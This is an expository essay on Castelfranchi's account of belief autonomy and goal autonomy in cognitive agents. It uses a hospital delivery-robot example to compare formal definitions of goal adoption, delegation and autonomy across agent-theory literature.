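# Belief autonomy and goal autonomy in cognitive agents on Castelfranchi's account

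## Cognitive agents and what it means to be autonomous

Belief autonomy and goal autonomy are two ways an agent can be independent of others. An agent has belief autonomy when it controls what it believes. It decides whether to believe what others tell it based on its own sources and evidence, and on how much it trusts them. An agent has goal autonomy when it has its own goals and adopts another agent's goal only because doing so serves one of them. The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi developed both ideas from the early 1990s onwards. He wrote mostly for artificial intelligence researchers, but he uses both people and machines as examples.

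Castelfranchi says on his research page at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome that he aims to study autonomous goal-directed behaviour as the root of all social phenomena. This is why a theory of social life should start with a single agent and what it can refuse. Trade, help, obedience and deceit all involve one agent getting another to do something, and they are hard to explain without knowing what the second agent already believed and wanted.

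### A robot with beliefs, goals and intentions

A hospital delivery robot might carry medicines and linen between the stores and the wards. All day it receives messages from the dispatcher who runs the delivery robots, nurses, porters, and a cleaning contractor's robots, which need the same lifts. Some messages are orders and some are requests. Others only give information, such as "the east lift is out of order", and a few of those are false.

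The robot is a cognitive agent if it holds explicit representations of beliefs, goals and intentions and acts on them. A belief is a proposition about the world that the agent holds true, for instance that the east lift works. A goal is an internal representation of a state of the world that the agent wants realised, for instance that the saline is on ward 6. A belief and a goal can have the same content but differ in how the agent uses it. If the robot believes that the saline is on ward 6, it has no reason to go there. If its goal is for the saline to be on ward 6 and it believes that the saline is still in the stores, it sets off. Castelfranchi (2011), in the lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, likens a goal to the set-point of a control system, such as the temperature set on a thermostat, because the agent compares the world with the goal and acts only if they differ.

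An agent can have a goal without pursuing it. The robot may want a corridor clear but be able only to wait, or it may leave the job to a porter who is already moving the beds. An intention is a goal that the agent has chosen and is committed to pursuing by its own action. In the lecture, Castelfranchi gives intentions two layers. The robot intends *that* the saline be on ward 6, and to achieve this it intends *to* take the west lift. He treats an intention as the last stage in processing a goal, after the agent has decided and planned, so it is not another basic component of the mind.

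This is close to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a standard way of designing agents. A BDI program stores beliefs about the world, desires (states it would like to bring about) and intentions (the desires it has committed to pursuing). It repeatedly updates its beliefs, chooses among its desires and acts on its intentions. The model draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view of intention. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, formalised that view in logic and specified the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal it has committed to.

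Castelfranchi objects to using "desire" as the general term for goals. In his lecture, desires are one kind of goal, pleasant and arising from within the agent, and many goals are not like this. A robot that takes saline to ward 6 on the dispatcher's order has a goal that came from someone else. Calling that goal a desire hides its origin, which is important in a theory about how goals pass from one agent to another.

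The word "explicit" in the definition also matters. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in their survey *Intelligent agents*, repeat the computer scientist Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description fits everything the switch does, but it is not useful because we already have a simpler mechanical one. Castelfranchi requires more than a description that fits. His *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022) distinguishes true goals, which the agent represents and which steer its behaviour, from mere functions, which are ends the behaviour serves without the agent representing them. The switch has a function but no goals, and the same is true of the delivery robot's brake if it simply locks whenever the floor tilts.

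### Autonomous from whom, and about what

People usually say that a robot is autonomous in the way they say that it is heavy, as if this were a property it carried around with it. Castelfranchi thinks the sentence is unfinished. His fullest short statement is "Autonomy for AGI", a commentary of barely two pages in the collection that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) edited as *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*. There he calls autonomy a relational notion: an agent is autonomous *from* something, and *as for* some matter, perhaps a skill, a resource or the freedom to act. The 2011 lecture adds the context. Put together, the complete sentence has four places to fill:

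> X is autonomous from Y, as regards matter M, in context C.

Suppose the hospital's fire doors open for the robot by day but lock at night, when a porter has to come with a key. The robot is then autonomous from the porter in getting through the doors by day, but not at night. The dispatcher has full control over what the robot carries but none over how it steers. The robot's program is the same in all these cases, so whether it is autonomous depends on from whom, in what activity and under what conditions.

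In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and his frequent co-author Rino Falcone (2004) treat dependence as the opposite of autonomy. An agent that is not autonomous from another, for a resource it needs and a goal it has, depends on that other agent. They add that joining a group or an organisation can both reduce and increase an agent's autonomy. The delivery robot has to follow the hospital's rules about corridors and quiet hours, which limits its choices, but membership may also give it a door code, so that it no longer needs the porter.

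Castelfranchi's scheme is broad, perhaps too broad, because it puts two rather different conditions under one heading. A robot stuck behind a locked door lacks a means of reaching its destination, but it may still have decided for itself where to go and why. A robot whose goals anyone can overwrite by radio lacks control over its own goals, and giving it door codes wouldn't change that. Someone who could rewrite its goals would have little need to control its access to doors. Belief autonomy and goal autonomy both belong with the second case because they concern who controls the contents of the agent's mind.

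### Stimuli and other agents

Y can be two sorts of thing. One is the physical environment. An agent is autonomous from stimuli when its behaviour depends on how it interprets an input, given its beliefs and goals, and not on the input alone. If a person is standing in the middle of the corridor, a toy car with a bumper switch backs away from them as it would from a wall. Given the same camera image each time, the delivery robot stops if it takes the person for the nurse waiting to sign for the parcel, steers round them if it takes them for a visitor, and may do nothing if it has no delivery to make. Castelfranchi adds that such an agent also acts on outcomes it anticipates but cannot yet sense. For example, the robot's route depends on the expected delivery of saline to ward 6, which has not happened yet.

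The robot's actions still have causes, since its beliefs came from earlier inputs and its goals came from somewhere too. The claim is only that no present input determines by itself what the robot will do. This is a fairly weak condition, and a thermostat arguably meets it, since a reading of 18 degrees switches the heating on or leaves it off depending on where someone has set the dial.

The other sort of Y is another agent, and autonomy from other agents is social autonomy. In "Autonomy for AGI" Castelfranchi describes these others as able or willing to influence, control or exploit the agent, which a wall cannot do. Autonomy from stimuli gives little protection against such influence and even creates a new way to exert it. The delivery robot acts on its interpretation of what it hears, so anyone who knows how it interprets messages can choose one that leads it to act as they want. For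 example, a cleaning robot that wants the east lift to itself can falsely report that the lift is broken instead of blocking the way. This trick would not work on the toy car with the bumper switch, because the car has no beliefs.

### Choosing the means and choosing the end

Within social autonomy, Castelfranchi distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, which he also calls goal autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy is free to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, while an agent with motivational autonomy has goals of its own.

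*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) shows most clearly how far executive autonomy can extend. It treats a task as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the resulting state of the world. In closed delegation the client specifies the task completely, as in "take the west lift to the third floor, turn left, put the box on the desk". In open delegation the client leaves part of the task unspecified, and may name only the result g, such as saline on ward 6 by noon. The contractor then has to find a plan and perhaps choose between several. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this share of the decision the contractor's discretion. Discretion can also cover whether to act at all. For example, a dispatcher may tell the robot to restock the ward "if it is the case", leaving the robot to work out when restocking is called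 for.

They argue that open delegation is often unavoidable because the client does not know enough. The dispatcher, for example, can't see which corridor is currently full of beds. Even a closed order leaves some control to the agent, which has to monitor and adjust its own movements as it carries the order out.

A helpful contractor may go further. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call critical help, the robot achieves the result the client asked for by a different plan. In hyper-critical help, it acts on an interest the client had overlooked, and may leave the delegated task undone. For example, a dispatcher orders a patient's medicine to ward 6, but the robot has learned that the patient moved to ward 2 an hour ago and takes it there instead. The robot shows initiative, but every step is for the dispatcher's sake. Falcone and Castelfranchi explicitly set aside the possibility that the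 contractor has goals of its own, so everything they describe, including disobedience, is executive autonomy.

A motivationally autonomous robot has goals of its own. If a nurse asks it to fetch a blanket, it will, roughly, do so only if this serves a goal it already has. In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi calls this the complete and true form of autonomy, and it seems fair to say that he regards the other forms as merely executive.

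The AI researcher Luc Steels had drawn the boundary elsewhere. As *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* reports, he holds that an automatic system becomes autonomous once it can form and adapt its behaviour while it operates, and that most robots fail because their designers still control them. A delivery robot that learned better routes every week would seem to meet the condition about adapting behaviour, even though it would still carry anything for anyone. The paper itself ties autonomy to choice, above all choice of goals, and refers to Castelfranchi for this idea.

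### Two current measures

Recent writing on AI agents mostly uses "autonomy" in a different sense. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the first level, the nurse would plan the delivery and ask the robot for help with parts of it. At the third, the robot would plan and carry out the delivery, consulting the nurse about preferences. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs unsupervised all day, counts as high in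 autonomy and low in agency.

In Castelfranchi's terms, the scale of Feng and colleagues measures autonomy from the user (Y) in getting the job done (M). This is sensible for a developer to measure, but an agent can have this kind of autonomy without goal autonomy, or the reverse. A delivery robot that works for weeks without supervision and obeys whoever messaged it last would rank near the top of the scale, yet it has no goal autonomy. Another robot might check with the dispatcher before every trip and turn down any errand that does nothing for its own goals. It would have goal autonomy despite ranking low on the scale.

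In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) holds that the richer the set of goals an agent can pursue, the greater its autonomy. A car that can only keep its lane has little autonomy, and one that also copes with overtaking, intersections and complex traffic has far more. But these goals make up the agent's mission, and Sifakis defines them as specifications of the services the agent provides. We can infer a good deal from their number about the range of situations the agent can handle, but nothing about whose goals they are. If a hospital loaded five hundred goals into its delivery robot, then on Castelfranchi's account the robot would gain competence, and perhaps executive autonomy, but its motivational autonomy would not change.

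### From the 1990s to "Autonomy for AGI"

Castelfranchi's account came out of a surge of interest in agents that began, according to Wooldridge and Jennings, in the mid to late 1980s. Until then, they write, mainstream AI researchers had paid fairly little attention to building whole agents. The interest extended to multi-agent systems, in which several programs with separate information and tasks have to deal with one another. Researchers did not agree on what an agent was. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers.

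In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings offered a minimal definition of an agent with four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Citing a paper Castelfranchi published that year, they wrote that autonomous agents operate without direct intervention by humans or others, and "have some kind of control over their actions and internal state". Thirty years later, Feng and colleagues measure roughly the first part, operation without intervention. Castelfranchi was interested in the second part, control. In his 1995 paper, he asked which features of an agent's design give it control over its own beliefs and goals. Part of his answer was a "double filter", in which an outside influence has to get past the agent's beliefs and then its existing goals.

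Some assumptions of the time made the question pressing. Wooldridge and Jennings list one called benevolence, which holds that agents have no conflicting goals, so each will always try to do what another asks. Benevolence makes cooperation easy to program, but it removes the need to explain why one agent would help another. Two years later, in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) set out the alternative at length. He argued that cooperation, exchange and organisation are all founded on the actions and minds of individuals, and that the basic ingredients are one agent delegating a goal and another adopting it.

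By 2012 Castelfranchi felt that the field had forgotten the 1990s debates about autonomy. His commentary "Autonomy for AGI" (artificial general intelligence) replies to a review of cognitive architectures by Kristinn Thórisson and Helgi Helgason, who had described autonomous systems as ones that perform tasks automatically and learn to perform them better with respect to their high-level goals. Castelfranchi praises much of the review but considers its theory of autonomy the main weakness, and he regrets that it leaves out the earlier debates. Other contributors to Duch and colleagues' collection were also unhappy with the definition, for different reasons. Antonio Chella, a roboticist in Palermo, held that no system is seriously autonomous without a body through which it develops in contact with the world. Castelfranchi asks which components of an agent's architecture make it autonomous,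 and from whom, and does not require the agent to have a body.

Castelfranchi considers two dimensions of autonomy crucial: goal autonomy and "autonomy in believing". A system with goal autonomy is "guided by its own internal motives" rather than merely executing orders with some freedom over when and how. An agent with autonomy in believing has independent sources of information, can integrate what it learns from them, and forms beliefs based on arguments and evidence, so it can resist wrong information and bad suggestions. It must also base its preferences and choices among goals on these beliefs. The hospital robot, for example, decides where to go based on its beliefs about lifts and wards, so a cleaning robot that could determine those beliefs would be choosing many of its errands.

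## Goal autonomy: having goals of one's own

A robot may know the state of every lift and ward in the hospital and still lack goal autonomy, because it does whatever anyone tells it to. Castelfranchi defined goal autonomy exactly with Rosaria Conte, a colleague at the Rome institute, and the computer scientist Frank Dignum. *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998) calls an agent goal-autonomous if, whenever it comes to have a new goal, it already has another goal that it believes the new one will help achieve. The belief that achieving one thing contributes to achieving another is called an instrumental belief.

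The paper is mainly about how agents come to accept norms, but the definition covers new goals from any source. An order is therefore never enough by itself. Obeying it must also serve one of the agent's own goals, though that goal can be quite minor. For example, a robot that the dispatcher sends to ward 6 might go only to reach the free charging point there.

### The goal generation rule

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum also write the idea as a rule for producing goals:

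> GOAL_x(q | r) ∧ BEL_x(INSTR(p, q)) → C-GOAL_x(p | GOAL_x(q | r) ∧ r)

Here x is the agent, q is a state of the world that x already wants, and r is the condition on which x wants it, so GOAL_x(q | r) reads "x has the goal q as long as r holds". The possible new goal is p. INSTR(p, q) means that achieving p contributes to achieving q, and BEL_x(INSTR(p, q)) means that x believes this. The arrow leads to a candidate goal, C-GOAL_x, which x will consider but has not yet chosen. The condition after the upright bar in C-GOAL_x means that x keeps p only while it still has the goal q and r still holds.

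Suppose x is the delivery robot, q is that the saline is on ward 6, and r is that the ward's order for saline stands. The robot believes that being on the third floor (p) would help get the saline to ward 6, so p becomes a candidate goal. If the ward cancels its order, r no longer holds and the robot drops both goals. If a porter has already taken the saline up, q is already true, so the robot no longer pursues it and doesn't go to the third floor.

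The rule also applies to other agents' requests. Suppose a porter asks the robot to push an empty linen cage out of the corridor, so p is now that the corridor is clear. If the robot's route to ward 6 runs along that corridor, the robot believes that clearing it would help, and the request produces a candidate goal. If the route runs the other way, the robot has no such belief and its goals don't change. The effect of the request therefore depends on what the robot already wants and believes.

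Formula 9 of the 1998 paper, as printed, has the letters inside INSTR in the wrong order for this rule. With INSTR(q, p), the agent would take on as goals whatever its present goals happened to help bring about. Delivering saline helps to empty the stores, so the robot would start wanting the stores to be empty. This must be a slip, because the rule only makes sense with p as the means and q as the end.

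The rule describes one way an agent can get a candidate goal, but the definition also requires that the agent get new goals in no other way. A robot that followed the rule perfectly would still not be goal-autonomous if it had an open radio port through which anyone could write a goal straight into its memory. To guarantee goal autonomy, an engineer would have to close every such route, and this depends on the robot's whole architecture. Castelfranchi's founding paper of 1995, *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, approaches the problem in this way.

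The definition also depends only on what the agent believes, which can be false, so a goal-autonomous agent does not necessarily act in its own interest. If a cleaning robot tells the delivery robot that moving the linen cage will restart the east lift, and the delivery robot believes it, moving the cage becomes a candidate goal even though it will not restart the lift. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a short summary of a 1995 book by Conte and Castelfranchi, reports that on their account an agent can be wrong about its own interests, and others can lead it to adopt a goal that is not in its interest.

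### Copying and helping

Agents get many of their goals by watching other agents. Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum distinguish three ways this can happen. An agent may copy what another does, copy what another wants, or help another get what it wants. All three can follow the same rule.

When the delivery robot copies behaviour, it need not know why the others behave as they do. It notices that the older robots always take the back ramp after lunch, concludes that taking the ramp would help it arrive on time, and forms the goal of doing so. To copy a goal, it must also understand what the other agent wants. The robot works out that the cleaning robots want to be fully charged before the night shift, sees that a full battery would be useful to it too, and comes to want one. It may charge quite differently from the cleaning robots, perhaps in short bursts between deliveries. When the robot helps,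 it also works out what another agent wants, but it wants *that agent* to get it. If a cleaning robot wants a full battery, a delivery robot that copies the goal will compete with it for the charging point, while one that helps will leave the charging point free.

Castelfranchi calls helping of this kind goal adoption. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi defines it as coming to have a goal because one believes that another agent has it. In the notation of the rule, with y as the other agent, x has adopted p from y when

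> GOAL_x(p | BEL_x(GOAL_y(p)))

so x wants p as long as it believes that y wants p. If the nurse no longer wants a blanket on bed 4, the robot stops wanting it there. A robot that had merely copied a goal would have no reason to drop it when the other agent did.

The lecture arranges the goals behind a single act of help in four layers. The top layer is the robot's motive, whatever it is. Next come the goal that the nurse get what she wants, the particular thing she wants, which is a blanket on bed 4, and finally the robot's intention to fetch one. The robot can drop a lower goal and keep a higher one. If the nurse changes her mind and asks for a pillow, the robot gives up the goal of putting a blanket on the bed but keeps the goal that she get what she wants.

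He then sorts adoption by its motive. Instrumental adoption serves a private goal of the helper, and the lecture illustrates it with Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker, who provide our dinner out of self-interest. The robot might carry a porter's linen so that the porter will hold the lift for it. In cooperative adoption, two agents share a goal and depend on each other to achieve it, as when two robots move a bed that neither could push alone. Castelfranchi admits that this could count as a kind of instrumental adoption, but he thinks it is significantly different. An agent in an exchange can gain by cheating once it has received its share, but a robot that lets go of the bed halfway defeats its own goal.

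The remaining kind is terminal or altruistic adoption, which he considers rare. Here the helper expects no private return.

Real cases are probably more mixed than this list suggests. According to the lecture, an agent may need an additional goal before it will act. For example, the robot might be willing to help the nurse, but only if the trip also takes it past a charging point. Such help is partly altruistic and partly instrumental, and it fits the definition because the errand serves at least one of the robot's existing goals.

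### Does altruism break the definition?

Purely altruistic help seems harder to fit into the definition. If the robot brings the blanket and expects nothing in return, p is a new goal and there seems to be no q for it to serve. The definition would then make every true altruist non-autonomous, which is odd because we don't usually think that people lose control of their goals by being kind.

The reply is that helping is itself one of the agent's goals. The robot may already want the patient in bed 4 to be comfortable. That goal is q, a blanket is a means to it, and the rule applies as usual. Castelfranchi's wording allows this reply, because he describes altruistic adoption as help that serves no higher *personal* goal, and he puts both selfish and other-regarding motives in the top layer of his diagram. He also insists that "self-motivated" does not mean selfish. The abstract of the 1995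 paper does describe "self-interested goal adoption" as guaranteeing an agent's control over its goals, but if the later lecture is a guide, this means only that the agent adopts a goal in order to achieve one of its own, which may be about someone else.

This seems right as far as it goes, since a goal can belong to the robot without being about the robot. But the reply works best when q is something like the patient's comfort, which a blanket might or might not improve. Suppose instead that q is the goal that the nurse has whatever she wants. Bringing the blanket is then an instance of q, rather than a means to it in the ordinary sense, as a lift is a means of reaching the third floor. If INSTR covers instances as well as means, everything the nurse asks for serves q just because she has asked for it.

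### The obedient robot

Now suppose the hospital gives the robot a single standing goal, which is to get done whatever the dispatcher orders. The dispatcher orders it to take linen to ward 2. The robot correctly believes that doing so would help get the dispatcher's orders done, so the errand becomes a candidate goal, and since the robot has no competing goal, it sets off. The same happens with the next order, and would happen if the dispatcher told it to park in front of a fire door. The robot believes every new goal is instrumental to a goal it already has, so it meets the 1998 definition in full, even though it never refuses an order.

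We can compare the obedient robot with one that has no standing goal and receives the dispatcher's orders directly as entries in its goal list. This second robot is not goal-autonomous, because it does not adopt the new goals to serve anything it already wants. Yet the two robots would look the same to anyone watching them in the corridor. If goal autonomy is supposed to protect an agent from having others decide its goals, it is hard to see how the obedient robot benefits from it.

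A natural fix is to give the robot more than one goal. An order then produces only a candidate goal, which competes with the robot's other goals. Castelfranchi's lecture describes two kinds of conflict between goals. They may contradict each other, as when the dispatcher wants the fire door blocked and the robot has a goal of keeping it clear, or they may need the same scarce resource, such as the last hour of battery. In either case, the robot might now refuse the order.

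How far this helps depends on how the goals are ranked. In *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020) give each of an agent's goals a priority level. To find the goals the agent actually pursues, we work down from the highest priority, adding each goal only if it is compatible with what the agent knows and with the goals already added. Suppose the robot has goals of patient safety, a charged battery and obedience. If obedience ranks below patient safety, the robot will leave the fire door clear. If obedience and the orders that follow from it rank above everything else, the robot will block the door and pursue its other goals only when they are compatible with the dispatcher's orders. Competing goals therefore help only if whoever sets the ranking lets some of them override obedience.

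An agent also doesn't need competing goals to be goal-autonomous. A robot whose only goal is that ward 6 never runs out of saline would be autonomous, even with nothing to weigh against that goal. It would still turn down the blanket, the linen cage and every other errand that doesn't help with the saline. The obedient robot also has only one goal, but the content of that goal is different. The saline robot has to consider stocks, lifts and corridors to find out whether an errand serves its goal, while the obedient robot only has to know whether the dispatcher has ordered the errand.

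So competition does not fix the definition, but Castelfranchi's view that autonomy is always autonomy *from* someone suggests a better repair. The 1998 definition mentions the agent x but leaves out the other agent y. We could add a condition: x is goal-autonomous from y only if y's wanting p is not enough by itself to make x believe that p serves one of x's goals. The obedient robot fails this test with the dispatcher but passes it with the nurses, porters and cleaning contractors, whose requests it ignores unless the dispatcher passes them on. This seems right, and the condition also separates the two altruists. A robot that wants patients to be comfortable can refuse a nurse who asks it to take away a cold patient's blanket, but a robot that wants the nurse to have whatever she wants cannot, so the second robot is not autonomous from her even if its motive is kind.

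### Styles of responding to others

De Giacomo and Lespérance's work helps test whether the ability to refuse is what makes an agent goal-autonomous. Their own aim was to create artificial companions that respond to people in more ways than a servant does, and they borrowed the Elementary Pragmatic Model from family therapy. In this model, one agent has a goal, another makes a proposal, and the first agent's *relational style* determines what it wants afterwards.

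If q is the agent's existing goal and p is the proposal, there are four kinds of outcome to consider: those that satisfy both, only q, only p, or neither. A style either keeps or drops each kind, which gives 2⁴ = 16 styles. For example, the robot may want its next delivery to be saline or linen, while a nurse proposes saline or blankets. The only other thing waiting in the stores is the patients' meals. Five of the sixteen styles then give these results:

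| Style | Goal after the exchange | Next delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | q | saline or linen |
| Sharer | q and p | saline |
| Acceptor | p | saline or blankets |
| Contrarian | not p | linen or meals |
| Neither | not q and not p | meals |

The acceptor takes orders, while the contrarian refuses everything the nurse proposes, even saline, which was its original goal. The contrarian's new goal depends on the nurse's proposal as much as the acceptor's does, although refusing makes it look independent. A nurse who understood this could get linen or meals from the contrarian by asking for saline or blankets. Refusal is therefore poor evidence of autonomy unless we know why the agent refuses.

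In De Giacomo and Lespérance's model, a style is a function of q and p alone, so the agent does not consider whether the proposal would help with anything. Castelfranchi's rule supplies this missing reason for adopting a proposal. But his rule allows an agent only to adopt or ignore a proposal, while De Giacomo and Lespérance can also describe an agent that compromises, or that comes out of the conversation wanting something neither party had suggested. They report studies in which people used all sixteen styles, though mostly those of the maintainer and the sharer, which is some evidence that people do not simply switch between obeying and refusing.

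De Giacomo and Lespérance's logic also bears on the obedient robot, because it requires every goal an agent adopts to have a parent goal above it. If the agent drops the parent, it drops the new goal too. This sounds much like Castelfranchi's requirement, but the top of the hierarchy is a trivial goal, that the actions performed so far have been performed, which is always satisfied. An agent may adopt any consistent goal directly beneath it. This is a sensible way to keep the mathematics uniform, and De Giacomo and Lespérance do not present it as a theory of autonomy. But it shows that we learn little from knowing that every new goal has a parent unless we also know what the parent is and how the new goal serves it.

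### Where the first goals come from

The definition explains each new goal by an older one, so it cannot explain them all. The robot wants to be on the third floor because it wants the saline on ward 6, and it may want the saline there because it wants its deliveries to arrive on time. Eventually we reach a goal that the robot does not have for the sake of another.

In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi lists possible sources of an agent's goals. Some goals are inborn, through evolution. Designers may build in others as a fixed set of motives. Someone may also write a goal into the agent from outside, but Castelfranchi says this isn't adoption because the agent has no real choice. Agents learn other goals by imitation or by finding a useful effect by chance. They adopt goals from others through orders, norms, help, exchange and cooperation. In these cases, they can always decline and need some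 motive to accept. They also discover goals by reasoning, when they plan and find that one thing is a means to another.

Adopted and discovered goals fit the generation rule well. Learned goals fit it only when the agent values them as means. Castelfranchi allows that an agent can also learn new final goals, and these are a problem for a definition that covers every new goal. The definition does not cover inborn and built-in goals, because the agent had them from the beginning.

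That exemption for built-in goals makes the definition depend on how an agent's goals change, so we cannot apply it by inspecting the goals the agent has at one moment. Suppose a technician writes "keep corridor B clear" into a robot's memory on Monday, before anyone has switched it on. The goal is built in, and the robot may be fully goal-autonomous. On Tuesday the technician sends the same words by radio into the memory of an identical robot that is already running. This robot has acquired a goal that serves nothing it already wanted, so it is not fully goal-autonomous. By Wednesday the two robots could have identical memories and treat every request in the same way. The distinction is defensible because the second robot was already an agent with goals of its own, which the technician bypassed, while the first was not yet an agent. But this defence also implies that a designer can settle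 almost everything a robot will ever want without reducing its autonomy, provided the goals are installed before the robot is first switched on.

### Motivations that produce goals

In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno (1995) try to stop the regress with motivations rather than another goal. They sort everything in the world into levels. An object has features and can do things. An agent is an object that serves some goal, whether or not it knows it, so a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it produces its own goals. Agents without motivations, which they call server agents, serve only the goals of others.

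In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) distinguish motivations from goals, which describe states of the world. In their example, greed is a motivation that gives rise to the goal of robbing a bank. They represent a motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is the kind of motivation, v is a number for its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed. Hunger, for instance, would have a variable strength that rises while the agent goes without food and falls when it eats.

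The agent also has a store of known goals. To generate new goals, it scores each possible set of these by how much achieving the set would serve its motivations, given the goals it already has. It then adopts the set with the highest score. The 1998 version lets it discard goals by a similar calculation. Their earlier paper describes a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low, and the goal of pausing when it has worked so long that it might overheat.

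Luck and d'Inverno set a stricter condition than Castelfranchi for taking up another agent's request. Castelfranchi's rule makes a request a candidate if the agent believes that it serves any existing goal, and leaves competition among candidates to a later choice. Luck and d'Inverno make competition part of the condition for adoption, so an autonomous agent takes up a request only if no other set of goals in its store would do more for its motivations at that moment. A delivery robot built this way might be willing to bring the nurse a blanket but still decline because recharging would serve its motivations slightly better.

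This stops the regress of adopted goals, but it mostly replaces the question of where goals come from with the question of where motivations come from. In the 1998 paper the motivations are a fixed set, which one can regard as innate. In a machine, a designer presumably chose them. The designer also has to stock the store of goals, and since the agent can take goals only from that store, "generating" a goal really means selecting one. Luck and d'Inverno's later chapter with Steve Munroe, *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*, accepts much of this openly. On their strong view of autonomy, nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside, but its designers can give it motivations that guide and limit what it does.

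Their theory allows an obedient agent to be autonomous. If a designer gives a robot one motivation, a sort of deference that is satisfied whenever the dispatcher's wishes are carried out, the robot generates goals from that motivation and therefore counts as autonomous. The chapter with Munroe describes a more sympathetic case, in which an autonomous agent decides to submit to another's authority because this serves its own interests, as people do when they defer to an expert. A robot that obeys the dispatcher because the dispatcher knows the corridors better has a reason for obeying, and would stop if the dispatcher's directions kept leading it into locked doors. The deferential robot has nothing that could give it a reason to stop. The presence of motivations does not capture this difference, since both robots have them.

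### Does the origin matter at all?

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, understand an agent's autonomy as a kind of authenticity. What the agent does and which goals it forms must always be influenced by what it has itself learned and achieved over time, as well as by its abilities and surroundings. A single-celled organism regulates itself but is not authentic in this sense, because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on its kind and not on its individual experience. Luck and d'Inverno hold that innate motivations make an agent autonomous, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would not count something with only innate responses as an agent.

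Their view is easy to apply to a robot that left the factory obedient and has learned nothing since. It is harder to apply to one that became obedient gradually because the dispatcher corrected it every time it hesitated. That robot's goals come from its own history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also take authenticity to exclude manipulative or distorting outside influences, and the dispatcher's corrections might count as such influences. But then we need a way to tell training from manipulation, which the robot's history doesn't provide by itself.

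Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, takes the opposite position, that an agent's autonomy does not depend on whether it produced its goals itself, had them since its creation, or received them from someone else. An agent is delegated if someone holds a *mandate* over it, and autonomous otherwise. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a person's behalf, which that person created and can revoke. Owning an agent is not enough to make it delegated, since an owner may be able to shut it down without having any authority over which goals it pursues. On this view, most so-called autonomous cars are delegated agents, because the owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

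Ferreira's test classifies the obedient robot as delegated because the dispatcher, or the hospital, holds a mandate over it. We need not examine the robot's standing goal. But the test also classifies as delegated a robot that weighs every order against patient safety and its own schedule and often refuses, provided that the hospital can still revoke its mandate. And if the hospital closed and nobody held a mandate over the obedient robot any longer, it would immediately count as autonomous, even though it would still want only to do what the dispatcher ordered.

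These results are correct for Ferreira's question, which is who has authority over the agent and who must answer for what it does, as a hospital's lawyers would need to know. Castelfranchi asks what controls the agent's goals, and either authority or control can exist without the other. A hacker who can write goals into the robot's memory controls it without a mandate, and a hospital may still hold a valid mandate after its robot has stopped responding to its messages.

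On the origins of goals, though, the two positions are closer than they look. Castelfranchi lists many sources of goals, but his definition restricts only the goals an agent adds later, not the ones it starts with, whoever chose them. This restriction substantially protects an agent that starts with reasonably specific goals, such as keeping ward 6 stocked with saline, because most of what other agents might want from it will not serve those goals. It gives very little protection to an agent that starts with the goal of doing as it is told.

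## How others change an agent's goals through its beliefs

A robot with specific goals refuses most requests. But it uses its beliefs to work out what serves those goals, so someone who can change its beliefs can often change what it sets out to do. On Castelfranchi's account, others can change an agent's goals only through its beliefs. In the 2011 lecture, he asks where one should act on another agent's mind to change its behaviour, and answers with a diagram in which the agent's goals and intentions are all based on beliefs.

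### The double filter

Castelfranchi's double filter consists of what we can call a belief filter and a goal filter. The agent must first believe what an outsider conveys to it, and then conclude that a new goal would help it achieve one it already has.

Suppose the delivery robot receives a message, apparently from a nurse, asking for a blanket on bed 4. A request is neither true nor false, so the robot has to judge whether the nurse sent the message and whether she really wants the blanket. If it accepts both, it has a new belief about what the nurse wants. The message has then passed the belief filter, but it hasn't changed any of the robot's goals yet, so the robot may still not bring the blanket.

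The robot then checks whether having a blanket on bed 4 would serve any of its own goals. It may, if the robot wants patients to be comfortable or needs the nurse to sign for a parcel. If it does, having the blanket there passes the goal filter and becomes a candidate goal under the goal generation rule. It becomes an intention only if the robot chooses it over competing goals, such as delivering saline to ward 6 or recharging a low battery, and settles on a way to carry it out.

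The nurse's request can therefore fail for several reasons that look the same to someone on the ward. The robot may doubt the message, see no use in complying, have something better to do, or not know where the blankets are. She would need a different remedy in each case, such as proving who she is, giving a reason, explaining the urgency or giving directions. But all of these remedies involve giving the robot information to believe.

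The goal filter depends partly on the belief filter. The robot's goals are its own, but it must also believe that the blanket would serve one of them. The nurse can supply that belief by telling the robot that she can't sign for its parcel until the patient is warm. A sender who knows what the robot wants, and whom the robot believes, has therefore met most of the conditions for getting past both filters.

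### Which beliefs carry a goal to an intention

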